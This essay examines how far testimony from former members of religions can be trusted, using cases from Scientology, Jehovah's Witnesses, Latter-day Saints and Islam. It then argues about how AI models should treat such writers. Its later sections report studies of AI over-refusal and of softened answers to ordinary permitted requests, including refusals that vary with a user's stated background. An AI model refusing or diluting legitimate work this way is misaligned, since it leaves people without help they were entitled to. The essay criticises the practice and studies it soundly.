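In the 1970s, worried parents in North America hired "deprogrammers" to get their adult children out of new religions such as the Hare Krishnas and the Unification Church, often by force. The deprogrammers then pressed the members to denounce the group in public. In 1975 Linda Epstein, a 19-year-old Hare Krishna, spent three nights with deprogrammers in Toronto and signed a prepared statement saying she would have killed her parents if the movement's leaders had ordered it. She had rejoined by the end of the year. *The History of Credibility Attacks Against Former Cult Members* (Kent and Swanson, 2017) reports that she later said she had signed under duress.

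In 1979 the sociologists David Bromley, Anson Shupe and J. D. Ventimiglia applied the term "atrocity tales" to stories told by former members of the Unification Church and their supporters. They argued that these stories made the church look dangerous and helped to justify deprogramming. They wrote that the truth of a story was often hard to establish and also "irrelevant". This approach is reasonable for studying how stories spread, but it gives no reason to think the stories are false. Shupe went further in 1981, writing that movements trying to repress a religion eagerly recruited former members to supply evidence, "however embellished and exaggerated".

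In his 1994 essay *Apostates and New Religious Movements*, the Oxford sociologist Bryan Wilson questioned former members' accounts because of their motives. Wilson argued that a person who joins a religion and later condemns it has to explain both decisions. He can do so by saying that the group manipulated him into joining and that he left when he came to his senses. This story also shifts the blame to his former friends, and newspapers like to print it. Wilson concluded that neither a researcher nor a court "can readily regard the apostate as a creditable or reliable source of evidence".

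Kent and Swanson read this as a complete rejection of former members' evidence, though the word "readily" stops slightly short of that. In 1990, Wilson had only asked researchers to use such evidence with "circumspection". Kent and Swanson also point out that Scientology published the essay. This doesn't refute Wilson's argument, but Scientology had an obvious interest in promoting it.

Bromley later distinguished three kinds of leaver. A defector leaves a respected organisation, usually without a public fight. A whistleblower reports particular misconduct to outsiders. An apostate leaves a group that many people already regard as subversive and joins a coalition opposed to it, which helps shape their account. Most former members are not apostates in this sense. Chryssides, in *The Insider/Outsider Debate*, likewise treats the "career apostate", who writes and gives interviews about the experience,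 as one of several types of former member.

According to Bitter Winter, a magazine sympathetic to new religions, surveys suggest that apostates may be a minority of former members in even the most controversial groups, and that most of the others don't care to discuss their past. This can badly distort what the public hears, even if every published account is true. Suppose 1,000 people leave a religion and 50 of them are angry. If 40 of the angry ones and 10 of the others publish accounts, 80% of the accounts will come from angry former members, who are only 5% of those who left.

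### Are current members more reliable?

In 1996, the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki compared 176 current members of new religious communities with 105 former members, using 109 members of non-religious communes as a control group. The former members' answers were no less consistent than those of the other two groups. This is evidence against the idea that leaving a religion makes people unusually unreliable witnesses, though consistent answers can still be wrong.

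Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had voluntarily left the Unification Church, the Hare Krishnas or the Children of God. In *Post-involvement attitudes of voluntary defectors from controversial new religious movements* (1984), he reported that 67% felt "wiser for the experience", while 9% felt duped or brainwashed and 7% felt angry. These figures suggest that the bitterest accounts are unusual, as the sceptics say, but also that most people who leave have no grudge that would make them poor witnesses.

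Wright found his subjects through posters and newspaper advertisements at universities, so they may not be typical. For a later book he compared 45 leavers with 45 current members, whom the groups had helped him find. Dole (1991), a psychologist who believed that brainwashing was real, objected in *Book Review* to this way of finding members and to Wright's selective quotation. He also pointed out that people who had never met anti-cult campaigners were unlikely to use the campaigners' vocabulary. He then picked lines from Wright's interviews that sounded like descriptions of mind control, such as "they had the authority to tell you anything".

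Researchers in the 1980s linked the harshest accounts to deprogramming and contact with anti-cult organisations. In 2009 Carmen Almendros and three colleagues tested this link with 101 former members of various groups in Spain. People who had left after counselling or against their will reported about as much psychological abuse as people who had left on their own, and contact with a cult-awareness association made no significant difference. But the researchers had recruited people from groups they classed as abusive, so the result may not apply to other religions.

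Current members have motives too. Wilson himself observed that converts learn to describe their conversion in the way their group expects. Members may also fear punishment for criticising the group, or want to protect something they love. Michael Langone, who ran an American organisation concerned with cults, complained that sociologists had coined the term "atrocity tales" but never called members' praise "benevolence tales".

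In an English custody case in 1995, the same judge heard both kinds of witness. A grandmother wanted custody of a small boy whose mother belonged to The Family, previously called the Children of God. The hearing lasted 75 days and covered 10,000 pages of evidence, according to CESNUR, a centre that studies new religions. Lord Justice Ward was on guard against exaggeration by former members, some of whom were campaigning against the group, and he found instances of it. He thought one former member was determined to paint "as perverted a picture" as she could.

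Other former members impressed Ward. The founder's granddaughter described an exorcism so extreme that he began to doubt her. He later read what appeared to be the group's transcript of the event and concluded that her complaint had been moderate. Several current members lied to him or evaded his questions. The group denied encouraging women to make sexual videos for its founder, but the grandmother then produced some of the tapes.

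The grandmother still lost the case. According to Fowler's *Grandmother loses battle for 'child of God'*, Ward accepted that the group had genuinely renounced the founder's pornographic teachings. The former members' truthful accounts of their own childhoods didn't settle what the boy's would be like.

Kent and Swanson use the judgment and an American dispute to refute Wilson. In the American dispute, a group's leaders sued two former members for defamation but had to stop claiming that scientists had tested their "healing instruments". Two cases are enough to disprove a rule that courts should never rely on former members, but they can't show how often former members are right, particularly since Kent and Swanson chose the cases. Kent also had a stake in the argument, because other sociologists had criticised him for using the accounts of eight former Scientologists, which he had combined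 with court documents and the church's own policies.

### Four kinds of claim

How much to trust a former member depends on the claim. A woman who has left the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints might, for example, write about the private interviews that bishops, the church's local lay leaders, hold with teenagers.

A former member might write about her interviews with a bishop when she was 14, "I felt ashamed after every interview." This is a claim about her own experience, and she is the best witness to it, though her memory may have changed and other former members may have given her words for it that she didn't have at the time. If the bishop says he was always kind, he isn't contradicting her, because she could have felt ashamed even if he was.

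A former member who says "My bishop asked me about sex when I was 14" is describing a checkable event. A diary entry, a letter or a friend she told at the time could support her account, and the bishop might deny it. The lack of a written record from the church would be weak evidence against it, because such conversations aren't normally recorded.

If she writes "Bishops ask children about sex," she is claiming that the practice is general, but her own interview shows only that one bishop did it. Finding out how many do would require the church's instructions to bishops, a survey, or accounts from many congregations by people who don't know each other. The claim also needs a date, because in 2018 the church changed its guidelines to let a young person bring a parent or another adult to the interview.

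Finally, she might write, "A loving God would never want this." Anyone can check whether the church teaches what she says it does, but no document can prove or disprove her judgement of that teaching. Her years in the church help her describe the doctrine accurately, but they don't make her right about God, any more than forty years of attendance would make a believer right.

### An allegation that the files supported

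An Australian public inquiry heard from a woman it called BCG, who grew up in a strict family of Jehovah's Witnesses. Her father, who had a position of responsibility in the congregation, sexually abused her. When she told the elders, they made her repeat the allegation in front of him. Her sisters accused him too, but the elders decided there wasn't enough evidence. They expelled him for an extramarital relationship instead, and he confessed to abusing BCG only when he appealed. About three years later they let him return.

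About ten years later, BCG left the religion and went to the police. She said she had found it hard to go earlier because she feared expulsion. After three trials, a court sentenced her father to three years in prison, according to the *Report of Case Study No. 29* (2016) by the Royal Commission into Institutional Responses to Child Sexual Abuse.

BCG could know how the elders had treated her, but not whether elders elsewhere did the same. The inquiry answered much of that question from the organisation's own files, which recorded allegations of child sexual abuse against 1,006 members in Australia. It found no evidence that the organisation had reported any of them to the police or another authority. The inquiry also heard that the organisation had expelled 401 members after internal hearings and later readmitted more than half of them, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2015).

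The organisation replied that it abhors child sexual abuse and does not protect abusers. It argued that abuse within a family is not institutional abuse, and that it runs no Sunday schools or youth groups that separate children from their parents. Its elders could act only on a confession or the evidence of at least two witnesses, who might have seen separate but similar incidents. The Royal Commission into Institutional Responses to Child Sexual Abuse concluded in *Report into Jehovah’s Witness organisations released* that keeping this rule showed a serious lack of understanding of child sexual abuse.

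These findings strongly support the claim that the Australian organisation had a general practice of not reporting allegations. They don't show that all 1,006 men and women were guilty, that elders in every country did the same, or that an ordinary Witness is likely to be an abuser.

### A story that fell apart

Ergun Caner became well known among American evangelicals after the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a former Muslim who could explain Islam. By 2005 he was running the seminary at Liberty University, a Christian university in Virginia. In talks and sermons he said that he had grown up in Turkey, and in one he said that he had trained as a jihadist until he was 15. But a 2002 book he wrote with his brother said that the family had moved to Ohio when he was a young boy.

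A Muslim and a Christian did much of the checking. Mohammad Khan, a 22-year-old computing student in London, posted 17 of Caner's talks online with comments, and pointed out that when Caner claimed to recite the Islamic creed, he was quoting a different text. James White, who defends Christianity in debates with Muslims, found no record of two debates Caner claimed to have had. White also alerted many Southern Baptists, who tracked down Caner's speeches, sermons and court documents to challenge his account, according to Christianity Today's *Bloggers Target Seminary President* (2010).

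Liberty University first defended Ergun Caner, but in June 2010 four of its trustees found that he had contradicted himself about "dates, names and places of residence". He lost his post as dean but stayed on as a professor. The trustees found no evidence against his basic claim to have been a Muslim who converted as a teenager, according to Christianity Today's *Liberty University Cuts Caner as Seminary Dean* (2010). His publisher relied on that finding when it stood by his book, according to Christianity Today's *Kregel Defends Ergun Caner Bio Book*.

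Caner probably was a former member, but he still misled people about his life, so membership doesn't guarantee accuracy. His case also fits part of Bromley's theory, since his audiences wanted a particular kind of story. Roy Oksnevad, who directed Muslim ministries at Wheaton, a Christian college, told Christianity Today that there could be "a lot of church pressure on ex-Muslims to talk very negatively".

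### Are ex-Muslim authors being used?

Critics make a similar charge against two much better-known writers, Ayaan Hirsi Ali and Maajid Nawaz. They call them "native informants", insiders who tell a Western audience what it already wants to believe about Muslims. In *Islam's New 'Native Informants'*, an essay in The New York Review of Books, Malik (2018) wrote that the two seemed to have been "recruited to the right's agenda", which she considered increasingly hostile to Muslims and immigrants. She noted that Hirsi Ali had joined the American Enterprise Institute, a right-wing think tank in the United States.

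The argument is partly about which former members get heard. In al-bab's *Ayaan Hirsi Ali* (2017), a critic described Hirsi Ali as probably the only ex-Muslim many Americans had heard of, although there are plenty of others. Many of the former Muslims Simon Cottee interviewed in Britain and Canada were just trying to get on with their lives. If politicians and broadcasters keep choosing the author who condemns Islam as a whole, their audiences may think she is a typical former Muslim, and Muslims living among them may suffer as a result.

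Hirsi Ali responds that Muslims need this kind of criticism. In *Heretic*, as quoted in The New York Review of Books, she called the suppression of critical thinking the "biggest obstacle to change within the Muslim world" and hoped to start a discussion among Muslims. Nawaz has accused parts of the left of abandoning dissenters within Muslim communities. Quillette's *Free Speech and Islam in Defense of Ayaan Hirsi Ali* (2016) accused "pseudo-liberals" of trying to discredit her as a hate-monger, even though she is a victim of genital cutting.

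Hirsi Ali's critics are right that her fame doesn't make her representative. But who her allies are doesn't affect whether her statements are true. If being quoted by hostile people made an author unreliable, those people could discredit any reformer by praising her. Hirsi Ali had also received death threats, which gave her reason to accept help from whoever offered it.

Her claims also need separate treatment. She admitted giving false information in her Dutch asylum application, and relatives have denied on television that anyone forced her to marry. This matters to a biographer describing how she reached the Netherlands, but it has no bearing on whether she interprets a Quranic verse correctly, which a reader can check against the text and the work of Muslim scholars. Her claims about what most Muslims believe need survey evidence, regardless of what happened to her as a girl.

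### What should an assistant do with each claim?

An assistant can consider what kind of claim it is handling, even though it can't question witnesses for 75 days. The sociologist Eileen Barker founded Inform to provide reliable information about minority religions. Her *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* (2011) discusses triangulation, or checking a claim against several kinds of source. An assistant with a search engine can do a modest version of this.

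When a former member describes a personal experience, the assistant usually only needs to make clear whose experience it is. In a memoir, the first person already does this. When writing about a former member in the third person, the assistant can write that she remembers feeling ashamed. It has no reason to demand proof of a feeling or to correct it.

When a writer makes an accusation about an event, the assistant can ask whether she saw it herself, when it happened and whether anyone else can confirm it. The Australian inquiry required stronger proof for more serious allegations, and an assistant should take more care over "he abused children" than over "he shouted at me". If it can't verify the accusation, it should tell the user so rather than quietly delete the sentence, because the allegation may be true and the writer may be the first person to make it.

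Claims about general practice need the most checking and often need narrowing. For example, the evidence doesn't fully support "Elders never report child abuse", but it is accurate, and arguably more damaging, to say that an Australian inquiry found no evidence that the organisation had reported any of the 1,006 accused members in its files. Similarly, Claude's warning about the Witnesses could have cited the small interview study on shunning instead of claiming that former members "consistently" report it.

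When a writer criticizes a doctrine, the assistant should make sure that the religion teaches it, then let her argue against it as strongly as she likes.

The assistant should include the religious body's response when it is answering in its own voice, such as when a user asks whether elders cover up abuse. If a former Jehovah's Witness asks for help with her own testimony, adding the organisation's defence without asking would soften her account. The assistant can tell her about the response separately, especially if it contradicts one of her facts, and let her decide what to do with it. It should take the same approach with a believer who wants to write that his church has never mistreated anyone.

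None of these doubts makes testimony hateful. If a former Scientologist gets the year of an event wrong, or blames her supervisor for an order that came from someone else, she has made a factual error but hasn't attacked Scientologists for their religion. The supervisor she wrongly blamed may have a complaint about defamation. A filter that removed her post as hate speech because nobody could verify it would be applying the wrong rule. The same rule would also remove many believers' accounts of answered prayers, which nobody can verify either.

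Accurate claims can also be used to stir up hatred of believers. The figure of 1,006 accused Witnesses is correct, but someone could put it on a leaflet urging parents to keep their children away from a local Witness family. Caner's claim that he grew up in Turkey was false but insulted nobody, though his story about jihadist training could have made people afraid of Muslim neighbours.

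## Does refusal silence these critics, and should their history earn an exception?

A former member of a religion can have accurate information and still be unable to get it to anyone. An AI assistant's refusal to write a text usually silences her less than the removal of a finished post does, because she can write the text herself or try another assistant. But some people can do neither, and refusing them without good reason is a serious wrong. A writer's history with a religion should help an assistant understand what she means, but it shouldn't entitle her to a text that would be too harmful to write for anyone else.

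### Degrees of silence

Someone can be silenced by being kept from publishing, by readers dismissing what she publishes, or by trimming her account until people will accept it. Philosophers have studied all three, mostly with women and racial minorities in mind.

#### Langton: words that don't count

Rae Langton, a philosopher at Cambridge, borrows a distinction from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Some rules forbid things, while others give people powers, such as the power to marry or make a will. A censored journalist faces a prohibition. In *Directive and Empowering Rules for Free Speech* (Langton, 2026), a Black South African who tries to vote under apartheid lacks a power. He can do what voters do, but no rule makes it a vote. Langton has called this "illocutionary disablement" since *Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts* (1993), which examined the claim that pornography silences women.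 On that view, a woman can say no to sex without the man taking it as a refusal.

A removed post is mostly a case of prohibition, because the platform has a rule, takes the post down and may suspend the account. But disablement helps explain how the mistake happens. The woman who quoted her brother's threat was reporting it, and the filter scored it as her own. Members of her support forum would have understood her, so restoring the post would solve the problem.

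An assistant's refusal fits Langton's theory less well. The user loses help, but she is still free to write, and her words still count as testimony. Langton argues that free speech requires enabling people to speak as well as leaving them alone, but she means the laws and conventions that make words count as a vote or a promise. An assistant's help is more like a typist's, since it goes into producing the words.

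Her theory applies better to what happens after the refusal. An appeal on Facebook has an effect because Meta's rules provide for it, but typing "I appeal" to a chatbot usually does nothing. Nossel, a member of Meta's Oversight Board, criticises Anthropic on these grounds in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*. She argues that users need a way to contest unexplained refusals, and that a "safe" non-answer can also limit their right to information.

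#### Fricker: words that nobody believes

Miranda Fricker, a philosopher at New York University, calls it "testimonial injustice" when prejudice lowers a speaker's credibility. In *Think Interview* (Fricker and Law, 2023), she explains that the loss can be slight, or so severe that the hearer never considers whether to believe the speaker. Sometimes nobody asks people like the speaker in the first place.

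A reader can reasonably doubt a former Scientologist whose dates conflict, but it is unjust to doubt her because "apostates lie" and to keep doubting after documents have confirmed what she wrote. A moderator who assumes that "I was one of them for thirty years" must be a trick is also treating the speaker unjustly.

An assistant can have a similar effect if it adds a warning to her essay that former members often exaggerate, but would add none to a believer's account of a miracle. Whether a program can be prejudiced is debatable, since Fricker's definition involves an emotional investment in a stereotype, but readers of the essay will trust her less either way.

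Some refusals resemble Fricker's extreme case, in which the hearer takes no notice at all. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 refusals in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave no reason, and 72% of them were identical: "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." A woman who received that reply after describing her father's violence for the first time would have no sign that the assistant had registered anything she said. When the subject was emotional, the model sometimes began with a line of sympathy. Newer models more often give reasons.

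Fricker also describes people who struggle to make an experience understood because others lack the concepts for it. A former Jehovah's Witness can use the word "shunning" to tell an employer or a doctor that her parents' silence follows a policy. If an assistant changes the word to "growing apart", it removes the policy from her account.

#### Dotson: words that the speaker cuts

Kristie Dotson introduced the idea of "testimonial smothering" in her 2011 paper *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing*. A speaker smothers her testimony when she cuts it down to what her audience has shown it can understand. Warman (2021), in *Testimonial Smothering and Domestic Violence Disclosure in Clinical Contexts*, sets out Dotson's three conditions:

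- The testimony is risky, because people could easily misunderstand it and form false beliefs that do harm.
- The audience has shown the speaker that it is likely to misunderstand.
- The misunderstanding comes, or seems to come, from a harmful ignorance linked to the audience's social position.

Dotson gives the example of Black women who keep quiet about domestic violence because listeners may take it as proof of a stereotype about African Americans. A former Muslim in England may leave her brother's threat out of her story for the same reason, if her neighbours already think that Muslims are violent. She would do this to avoid making life worse for her mother, who wears a headscarf on the bus, and not to protect her brother.

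Filters and assistants can give her another reason to cut parts of her account. After a platform has removed her post twice, she may drop the word "Muslims", the threat, or the religious reason her brother gave for it. The post is then still true but no longer explains what happened. In Dotson's sense, smothering is something speakers do to their own testimony, so an assistant's softened answer doesn't count. It leads to smothering if the user then starts leaving the accusation out of her requests.

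Readers also lose a say in what they hear. Joly Chock and Matheson point out in *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism* that a speaker who smothers her testimony decides for her audience, without asking, what it would be better off not hearing. When an AI softens its answer, neither the writer nor her readers get to make that decision.

Warman reports the objection, made against Dotson's second condition, that a speaker can reasonably expect an audience to misunderstand before it has done so. Many critics of religion will have read about AI models refusing other people's requests and may hold back as a result, though some of that caution may be out of date.

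### The argument that refusal is wrong

The argument that refusing to help former members wrongs them needs four premises:

1. People have a strong interest in describing what a religion did to them and in arguing against it.
2. Some of them can't do this adequately without an assistant.
3. The assistant has no good reason to refuse the text they want.
4. A company that offers writing help to the public wrongs a person if it withholds help she depends on without a good reason.

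Few people would deny that critics have this interest. Human rights law protects it, and others share it, including members with doubts and officials investigating abuse.

Only a minority of former members need an assistant. Hirsi Ali and Runnells wrote their books and letters before today's assistants existed.

The assistant has a good reason to refuse if the user wants believers driven out of town, but not if it is only reacting to the violence or swearing in a true story. Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) found this kind of reaction in two small Llama models in *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*. They gave the models interviews with 21 Black men who had survived shootings and other violence, and asked them to list the themes. On average, the models refused 44% of the requests, often on the grounds that the descriptions were too graphic, although many of the prompts explained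 that the purpose was research. One racial slur almost guaranteed a refusal, even though the men weren't using it as an insult.

The researchers called the result "narrative erasure". The Llama models were far smaller than the assistants most people use, and they were analysing testimony rather than helping to write it. Still, the missing accounts came from victims of the violence that led the models to refuse.

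The premise about what companies owe the public is the most open to dispute. Nobody would say that a human ghostwriter silenced an author by turning down a memoir she found distasteful, since there are many other ghostwriters with different tastes. But when a large AI company trains its assistant to avoid a subject, millions of people get the same answer. Anthropic itself accepts that refusing has downsides. Its constitution tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe, and describes deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as "epistemic cowardice".

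Another version of the argument doesn't depend on anyone needing an assistant. Suppose an assistant will write a new Jehovah's Witness's bitter account of her Catholic childhood, but won't write an equally bitter account for a new Catholic who grew up as a Witness. That is unfair to the second woman, even if she could easily have written hers without the assistant. A café that won't serve Muslims can't defend itself by saying they can eat next door. This is the stronger argument if assistants do treat people this differently, but nobody has run the experiment that would show it.

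### Can't she write it herself?

Defenders of refusal can reply that people wrote memoirs for centuries without AI. That is a good answer to a journalist who wants a quicker draft, but a poor one to someone who left school at fourteen to work for her religion, or who speaks Arabic at home and wants her social worker to read her account in English.

Such people may also get worse service. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarises a study of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 in which short biographies came before quiz questions. The models made more mistakes, withheld information more often and were more likely to sound patronising when the biography described someone with weaker English, less education or a home outside the United States. These models are now old, but a person who fits all three descriptions is among those with the most to gain from an assistant.

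Users can usually try another assistant easily. If four assistants each independently refused a fifth of requests, all four would refuse only one request in 625. But their refusals may well be related, just as all 20 models in the conversion study leaned the same way on Jehovah's Witnesses. And a user who doesn't notice that an answer has been softened has no reason to switch.

Secrecy makes switching harder. A teenager who shares a phone with her sister may have ten minutes alone with it, and each new account leaves another email for someone to find. She may never have told anyone that she has stopped believing. Warman notes that many women who tell doctors about domestic abuse meet disbelief or blame. If a user first reveals a secret to an assistant and it refuses to discuss it, the user may be less willing to tell a person. No study seems to have tested this with people leaving a religion.

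When a platform removes a post, its author can publish it elsewhere. That works for a general argument against a doctrine, which will find readers on any blog, but less well for a woman who wants her cousins to know why she disappeared, if they are all on Facebook. A former Witness whose support group meets on one platform can't take the group with her either.

These replies therefore refute the claim that refusal silences former members in general. Refusal may still silence those with limited language skills, privacy or time, and an assistant often can't tell which users they are.

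### The danger of copies

The strongest reason for refusing is that a text can do the same harm no matter who requested it. An assistant could turn one bitter post into five hundred, each in a different voice, and their readers might live in a town where someone has just attacked a mosque.

Some of those voices could claim to be former members. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) describes using AI to fabricate offensive content as a "manipulative" form of testimonial injustice. Five hundred invented stories of escape from Islam would make readers more afraid of Muslims. They would also harm real former Muslims, since readers who learned of the fakes would have reason to doubt everyone's story.

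Hostile speech can silence believers as well. If enough people think that all Scientologists are brainwashed, listeners may treat a Scientologist's reasons for joining as symptoms of brainwashing. On Langton's view, as McGowan explains in *On Silencing and Sexual Refusal*, the free speech of pornographers conflicts with that of women if pornography silences women in a way that violates their right to free speech. An appeal to free speech then can't settle the matter by itself. The same is true of a critic whose posts make people stop listening to believers.

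Langton follows Hart in asking which freedom matters more. Debates have rules against heckling because argument is more valuable than shouting. But it is harder to rank a former member's testimony against a believer's chance of a fair hearing.

#### When is this a reason to refuse one person?

Anthropic's constitution lists factors for weighing possible harm, including how likely and severe it is, how many people it would affect, how vulnerable they are, and whether the user could get the same thing elsewhere. Applied to religion, these factors lead to different conclusions for different texts.

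Suppose 1,000 people ask for help with a chapter about a violent brother, and ten of them want to stir up hatred of Muslims. If the assistant refuses, 990 people lose its help, and the ten lose only a story about one family, which would make clumsy propaganda. Suppose the same 1,000 people instead ask for a post saying Muslims are dangerous. If the assistant writes it, the ten get exactly what they want. If it declines, the other 990 can still post about the people who hurt them, and that would let them say nearly everything they wanted to.

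The risk of copying therefore justifies refusing one sincere author when the text would harm believers whoever used it and a narrower version would serve her almost as well. But it is a weak reason to refuse an account of particular events. A hostile group might quote a true account, but it could also quote a court judgment, and few people think courts should stop publishing judgments about religious leaders.

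Refusal also prevents less than it seems to. Anyone can type a one-line insult, and people can download models that run without a company's filters. An assistant mainly adds volume and variety, which a company can limit directly by stopping one account from generating hundreds of similar posts, while still helping the woman who wants one. Determined users will open more accounts, but they would also find ways around refusals.

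### Should a stated history count?

A company could design its assistant to judge the requested text alone, to give users credit for a background they claim, or to judge the text together with its purpose and audience.

If an assistant judges only the text, users gain nothing by lying about themselves. A former Latter-day Saint and a lifelong atheist who ask for the same essay on the Book of Mormon get the same help, as they should. But a short draft often leaves out what the assistant needs to know, such as whether "They are heartless" refers to six elders or to millions of people.

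#### Credit for having belonged

The case for giving former members extra freedom is that they know the religion, have often suffered for leaving it, and are more likely than strangers to be describing real events. The case against it is that believers are no safer when the person calling them vermin is a former member. Readers may even give the insult more weight because an insider wrote it.

An assistant also can't check whether a user is a former member. If former members could get texts that other users couldn't, people who hate the religion would quickly learn to say that they had left it. Asking for proof, such as a resignation letter or an identity document, would be worse than the problem, because the company would then hold a list of apostates that a government or a hacker might want and a court might order it to hand over. Proof of membership also wouldn't show that a story was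 true, as Ergun Caner's case made clear.

A rule like this would also miss many insider critics. Reformers haven't left, someone leaving in secret may not want to type it, and a husband who watched his wife's congregation shun her may never have belonged.

Stating a background can even make refusal more likely. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested four small models and found that they refused more often when the user claimed to have professional authority. In an earlier version of the study, *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026), refusals by a model called Apertus on sexual topics rose from 4 to 34 when the user claimed to be a lawyer. Two of the models refused more often in response to these polite claims than to an open attempt to get around their safety training. Haq and Saldías found that two other small models also refused more often when a user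 said he was Black, but almost never refused when the instructions were in African American English and didn't mention race.

Details about the user can change how larger assistants respond, too. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) added such details to requests on contested political topics. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of these requests and GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4%. Two Llama models' refusal rates differed by 8 to 17 percentage points depending on the user's stated race or ideology. None of these studies included a user who had left a religion, but a former member can't assume that mentioning she left will help her.

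#### A precedent for using context

The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) decision shows that context can matter without any proof of identity. In November 2021 an Instagram account about queer Arab culture posted pictures of Arabic words that people use to insult effeminate men. The user wrote in the caption that they had been abused with one of the words, did not condone their use, and wanted to "reclaim [the] power of such hurtful terms".

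Other users reported the post three times, and its owner appealed twice. Five moderators fluent in Arabic reviewed it in turn, and three decided it was hate speech. Meta eventually restored it because an employee happened to notice the removal and sent it to an internal team. The company couldn't explain the errors because its moderators don't record their reasons.

The Oversight Board called the removal a clear error. Meta's policy allowed people to use slurs about themselves or in an empowering way, and to quote hate speech in order to condemn it. The board considered the caption, the pictures and the account together, and did not ask the user to prove that he or she was gay. It said a statement of intent is not always necessary or sufficient, but should alert a moderator that an exception might apply.

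The same approach would help a former Muslim who quotes a threat, or a former Witness who jokingly calls herself an apostate. It would not excuse an attack on people who stayed. The Instagram user was reclaiming insults aimed at their own group, while a former member who insults believers has left the group she is insulting. The case also shows that a good exception isn't enough, since three people who could read the caption still got it wrong.

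A user can lie about purpose and audience as easily as about her past, but an assistant can write the purpose and audience into the text. If a woman says that her post is about her old congregation, the assistant can name the congregation in the first line. This makes the post clearer if she is telling the truth, and much less useful to her if she is lying and wants to attack all Witnesses. The assistant can also include her history, such as "I went to their meetings for thirty years," so that readers learn how she knows what she describes. She is responsible for the truth of that statement.

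### Three requests

The following requests are invented.

A woman who has left Islam asks for help with the English in a chapter of her memoir. The chapter quotes her brother saying "Apostates deserve to die" and includes the sentence "That year I hated every Muslim I met."

A Latter-day Saint father who intends to stay in his church asks for a leaflet opposing its policy on interviews between bishops and teenagers. He wants the church to require a second adult in the room and plans to give the leaflet to other parents. His notes include the line "Bishops use these interviews to prey on our kids."

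A man who has left Scientology asks for a post to his town's Facebook group that says, "Scientologists are dangerous, every one of them. Keep your children away from theirs."

The table shows what each design would probably do.

| Request | Text alone | Credit for stated background | Text, purpose and audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoir chapter | May refuse because of the threat and the hatred | Helps, if she says that she left Islam | Helps, and keeps both sentences |
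| Leaflet | Helps, but may refuse the line about preying | May write the accusation because he is a member | Helps, and asks what supports the accusation |
| Post about all Scientologists | Refuses | May write it | Declines those two sentences and offers a warning based on his experience |

#### The memoir chapter

If the assistant wrongly refuses, the woman suffers nearly all the harm, because she may publish in English that readers find hard to follow, or give up. If it helps and she has invented the story, her brother suffers most of the harm, and Muslims in general suffer some. A fabricated chapter could mislead people, but writing one is a slow and laborious way to spread hatred.

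The chapter does not need to be rewritten to remove the hate. Her brother made the threat, and the sentence about hating every Muslim describes how she felt during one year of her life. Changing it to "I felt let down by my community" would make the chapter less honest and, if she no longer feels that way, hide how much she has changed. The assistant would do better to ask whether her brother could recognise himself in the chapter and whether that would put her in danger.

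#### The leaflet

A wrongful refusal here would harm people who never spoke to the assistant. If the father is right about the policy, they include every teenager who is alone with a bishop because the leaflet never went out. If the assistant helps and the leaflet is misleading, it harms innocent bishops and frightens parents for no reason. The church can correct an error about its policy much more easily than a single bishop can clear his name.

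It makes little difference whether the father is a member, a former member or someone who never belonged to the church, because anyone may campaign against an institution's policy. But the line about preying accuses thousands of men of a crime. Offering to redraft that sentence is clearly better than refusing to help with the leaflet. The assistant could suggest "The church lets a teenager bring another adult. We want it to require one." This is accurate about the 2018 change and is also the better campaign line, since a parent who likes her own bishop might stop reading at "prey".

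#### The post about all Scientologists

In this case, wrongly helping would do more harm than wrongly refusing. It would hurt Scientologists in the town, and first their children, whom nobody might play with. It could also hurt a member who is thinking of leaving, because the post would confirm what she may have heard about hostile outsiders. The man loses very little if the assistant refuses just these two sentences, since he can type them himself, but if it refuses to discuss Scientology at all, he loses the chance to warn people about something that may have happened to him.

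Giving him credit for his background would produce the worst result, because his years in Scientology are not evidence about the children on his street. The assistant should ask about his purpose, since he may be afraid for a neighbour's son who has signed up for a course. It could then help him write about how he joined, what he paid, and how he lost contact with his sister. Parents would learn more from that than from being told that every Scientologist is dangerous.

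*Reclaiming Arabic words* supports this kind of partial refusal. Meta had removed all the pictures in the post because of the words in some of them. The Oversight Board said that even if one picture had broken the rules, removing the whole set would have been disproportionate. An assistant makes the same mistake when it rejects a whole draft because of one sentence, and this is harder to justify because the assistant can edit the draft.

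An offer to redraft must be visible, though, or it becomes a softened answer. The assistant should show the original sentence beside the new one and explain the change. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reviews earlier research showing that users tend to prefer refusals that give reasons and alternatives. The assistant should also save such offers for sentences that matter. A writer who has to defend every angry line will start leaving out the anger before she asks for help, which is the smothering that Dotson describes.

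If the man turns the offer down and insists that he means every Scientologist, the assistant should decline to write those two sentences, tell him why, and still help him with the story about his sister.
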